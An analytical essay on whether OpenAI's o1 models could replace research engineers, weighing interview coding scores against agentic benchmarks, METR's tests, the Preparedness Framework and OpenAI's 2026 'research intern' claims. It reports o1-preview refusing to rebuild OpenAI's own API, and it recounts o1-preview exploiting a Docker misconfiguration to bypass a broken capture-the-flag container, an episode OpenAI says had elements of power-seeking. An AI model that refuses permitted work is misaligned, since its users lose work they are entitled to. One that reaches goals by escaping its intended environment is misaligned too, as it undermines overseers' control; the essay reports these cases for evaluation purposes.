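Handing in unfinished work as complete is a serious fault in an unsupervised worker, because somebody then has to check everything. That takes more time than helping an engineer who admits to being stuck. Refusals also lowered some of o1-preview's scores. It often declined to rebuild OpenAI's own programming interface, which reflects its safety training more than its skill.

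OpenAI's cybersecurity tests produced better evidence of resourcefulness. In one, o1-preview without mitigations had to break into a container and read hidden text, but a bug had stopped the container from starting. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration error gave it access to Docker's controls. It briefly tried to find out why the container wouldn't start, then launched a new copy of it with a command that printed the hidden text.

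OpenAI described this as benign and within the range of ordinary system administration, though it also saw elements of power-seeking. In this single attempt, the model recovered from an obstacle that nobody had planned, an ability that interview questions with supplied tests don't measure. It also met the goal without doing the exercise, which an employer might not welcome. Across the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI found that the models often began with a sensible strategy but sometimes failed to change course when it didn't work.

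The most favourable long test for o1-preview is in the system card for the full o1. MLE-bench contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given problem. A model typically gets 24 hours for each. OpenAI found that o1-preview, given ten attempts per competition, earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of them. That is a good result on work that resembles part of a research engineer's job, but the competition organisers had already chosen the problem, prepared the data and decided how to score the answers. The post-mitigation version of the full o1 scored 13 points lower than o1-preview, and OpenAI rated it Low for autonomy as well.

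### Why METR set no upper limit

METR, the research nonprofit that tested the models before release, found that they did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated. It added that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they might do with better preparation.

METR had little time for that preparation. It received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024 and the later one on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September. With a basic scaffold, both o1 models struggled to use tools and to respond to the results of their actions. They were better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections.

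METR then built a scaffold around those strengths, using the o1 models to advise other models. These agents performed about as well as the best public model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did with METR's standard scaffold. An agent based on o1-preview also made non-trivial progress on two of seven difficult AI research tasks. METR thought only a small proportion of o1-preview's remaining failures reflected fundamental limitations.

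If most failures came from clumsy handling of tools, defenders of the hiring claim can fairly argue that the Low rating may have reflected the equipment as much as the model. But an employer deciding whether to replace an engineer in September 2024 would have needed a system that already worked, even if somebody could probably fix the failures later.

METR's findings also suggest why the interview made the o1 models look more capable than they were. The coding problems require writing a program in one step, which METR found was among the things the models did best. The problems require little tool use or reaction to feedback, both of which the models handled badly.

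### High interview scores and failed engineering tasks

OpenAI's other system cards report both interview results and results on more job-like tasks for the same model. GPT-4o scored 95% on the interview coding problems when it had 100 attempts at each. But it failed in all 100 trials of tasks related to autonomous replication, such as loading a language model onto a rented cloud machine. It completed individual steps, such as logging into a machine, but could not reliably chain them together.

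The number of attempts does not explain this gap, since even one success in those 100 trials would have raised the score above zero. GPT-4o also failed all ten trials of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. With only ten trials, a model with a 25% success rate would still fail them all about 6% of the time. But GPT-4o clearly could not do such work dependably.

The contrast is even sharper for o3-mini, which solved 92% of the interview coding problems on the first attempt. In that model's system card, OpenAI (2025) describes a new test based on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. OpenAI gives the model a copy of one of its code repositories as it was before an employee made a particular change, along with a written description of what is needed. The model edits the files, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI says the test helps measure whether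 models can "automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer", which is very nearly the question in the Windows Central headline.

o3-mini scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that much of the problem was poor instruction-following and confusion over the format for calling tools. The model kept trying to use a command-line tool that did not exist, even after repeated examples and corrections, and the long exchanges that followed probably made matters worse. The 0% is therefore weak evidence that o3-mini could not have written the code. It is better evidence that a model can do very well on interview problems and still be unable to work in the company's own environment.

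OpenAI nevertheless rated o3-mini Medium for model autonomy, the first of its models to reach that level, mainly because a version with OpenAI's own tools scored 61% on SWE-bench Verified. The released o3-mini scored 39% with the older scaffold that OpenAI had used for o1-preview, slightly below the final o1-preview. The tool-using version was a slightly different checkpoint, but the tools probably accounted for most of the 22-point difference. Better tools might have raised o1-preview's score too, which supports METR's caution, although OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to use them.

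Less than three months later, o3 scored 44% on the pull requests and o4-mini scored 39%. OpenAI said both models were better at following instructions and using tools. It had also corrected a grading fault, but estimated that this would add only one to five points to earlier models' scores. From o3-mini to o3, the pull-request score rose by 44 points, while the interview coding score could have risen by at most eight. Most of the improvement on this more realistic test therefore came after the interview problems had become too easy to measure it.

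Even a score of 44% means that more than half of the changes were not completed. The test also omits the work of deciding which changes are worth making and what they should do. An employee has already done that, and OpenAI's staff have written the instructions. Someone who could only carry out those instructions would still need a colleague to find the work.

Models scored lower on less structured tasks. PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, graded on 8,316 items. o4-mini scored 24%, o1 scored 23% and o3 scored 18%. OpenAI reported new pull-request results for three models in these two cards. o3 did best of the three, but it did worse than the older o1 at reproducing research. Evidently, none of these tests alone can measure overall engineering ability.

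SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance software jobs, offers some support for the claim about o1. On the tasks where models had to choose the best of several proposed solutions, o1 earned $137,125 in notional fees, more than any other model OpenAI tested. o4-mini did much worse on these tasks, often because it misidentified the cause of the fault and so chose the wrong proposal. But every model earned far less than the $500,800 that the whole collection was worth.

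### OpenAI's own standard for a research engineer

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* replaced the broad category of model autonomy with one for AI self-improvement, and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a list of areas for further research. OpenAI reasoned that faster AI research was a distinct danger and needed its own tests.

The new High level for self-improvement refers to the same job as the headline. A model reaches it when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. This standard is more demanding than an interview because it depends on the effect on the whole company's research. A model that knew what a mid-career engineer knows would not meet it if researchers had to spend their days checking its work.

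At the High level, the model still assists researchers. The Critical level is closer to "unaided" because it requires fully automated AI research and development. Signs of that would be a superhuman research-scientist agent, or progress equivalent to the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. Those conditions go well beyond replacing an ordinary engineer, so the headline's claim falls between High and Critical.

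OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the High threshold in any category, even though both scored nearly perfectly on the interview coding problems. OpenAI explained that the well-specified coding tasks they succeeded at were "much simpler than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant".

### AI research work at OpenAI in 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI was making a much stronger claim about its systems. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's interview test two years earlier had covered tasks of about an hour.

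In mid-August, the AI agents used by OpenAI's researchers ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As recently as May, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents had also taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give each other. Several teams had held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell so far that one team stopped.

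eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio of 3.1 to 1 shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. An hour of an agent's running time can include waiting for an experiment or pursuing a wrong idea, and several agents may be working on something one person would have done quickly.

OpenAI's figures on supervision are more relevant to the fourth premise. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. An employer would expect to supervise an intern this way, and employers do hire interns, but the agents did not do the job unaided.

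OpenAI made these measurements itself and calls them preliminary. Another AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The company also warns that more code and more experiments may not speed up research proportionally, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. Researchers also had more computing power than before, which may account for some of the extra experiments.

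The hiring claim has held up fairly well as a guess about where OpenAI's work was heading. Someone who dismissed it in 2024 and expected AI to remain a minor help to the company's engineers would have been badly wrong by 2026. But the interview scores were poor evidence for it. GPT-4o had scored impressively while failing every replication task, and much of the later progress on OpenAI's pull requests came from using tools and following instructions over many steps, which the interview questions barely test.

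Later progress does not make the claim true of o1. The headline's question was why OpenAI would keep hiring engineers now that o1 existed, but in September 2024 o1 could not finish the main agentic tasks OpenAI set it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three and a half years after the headline, and even that system is supposed to work under human supervision.
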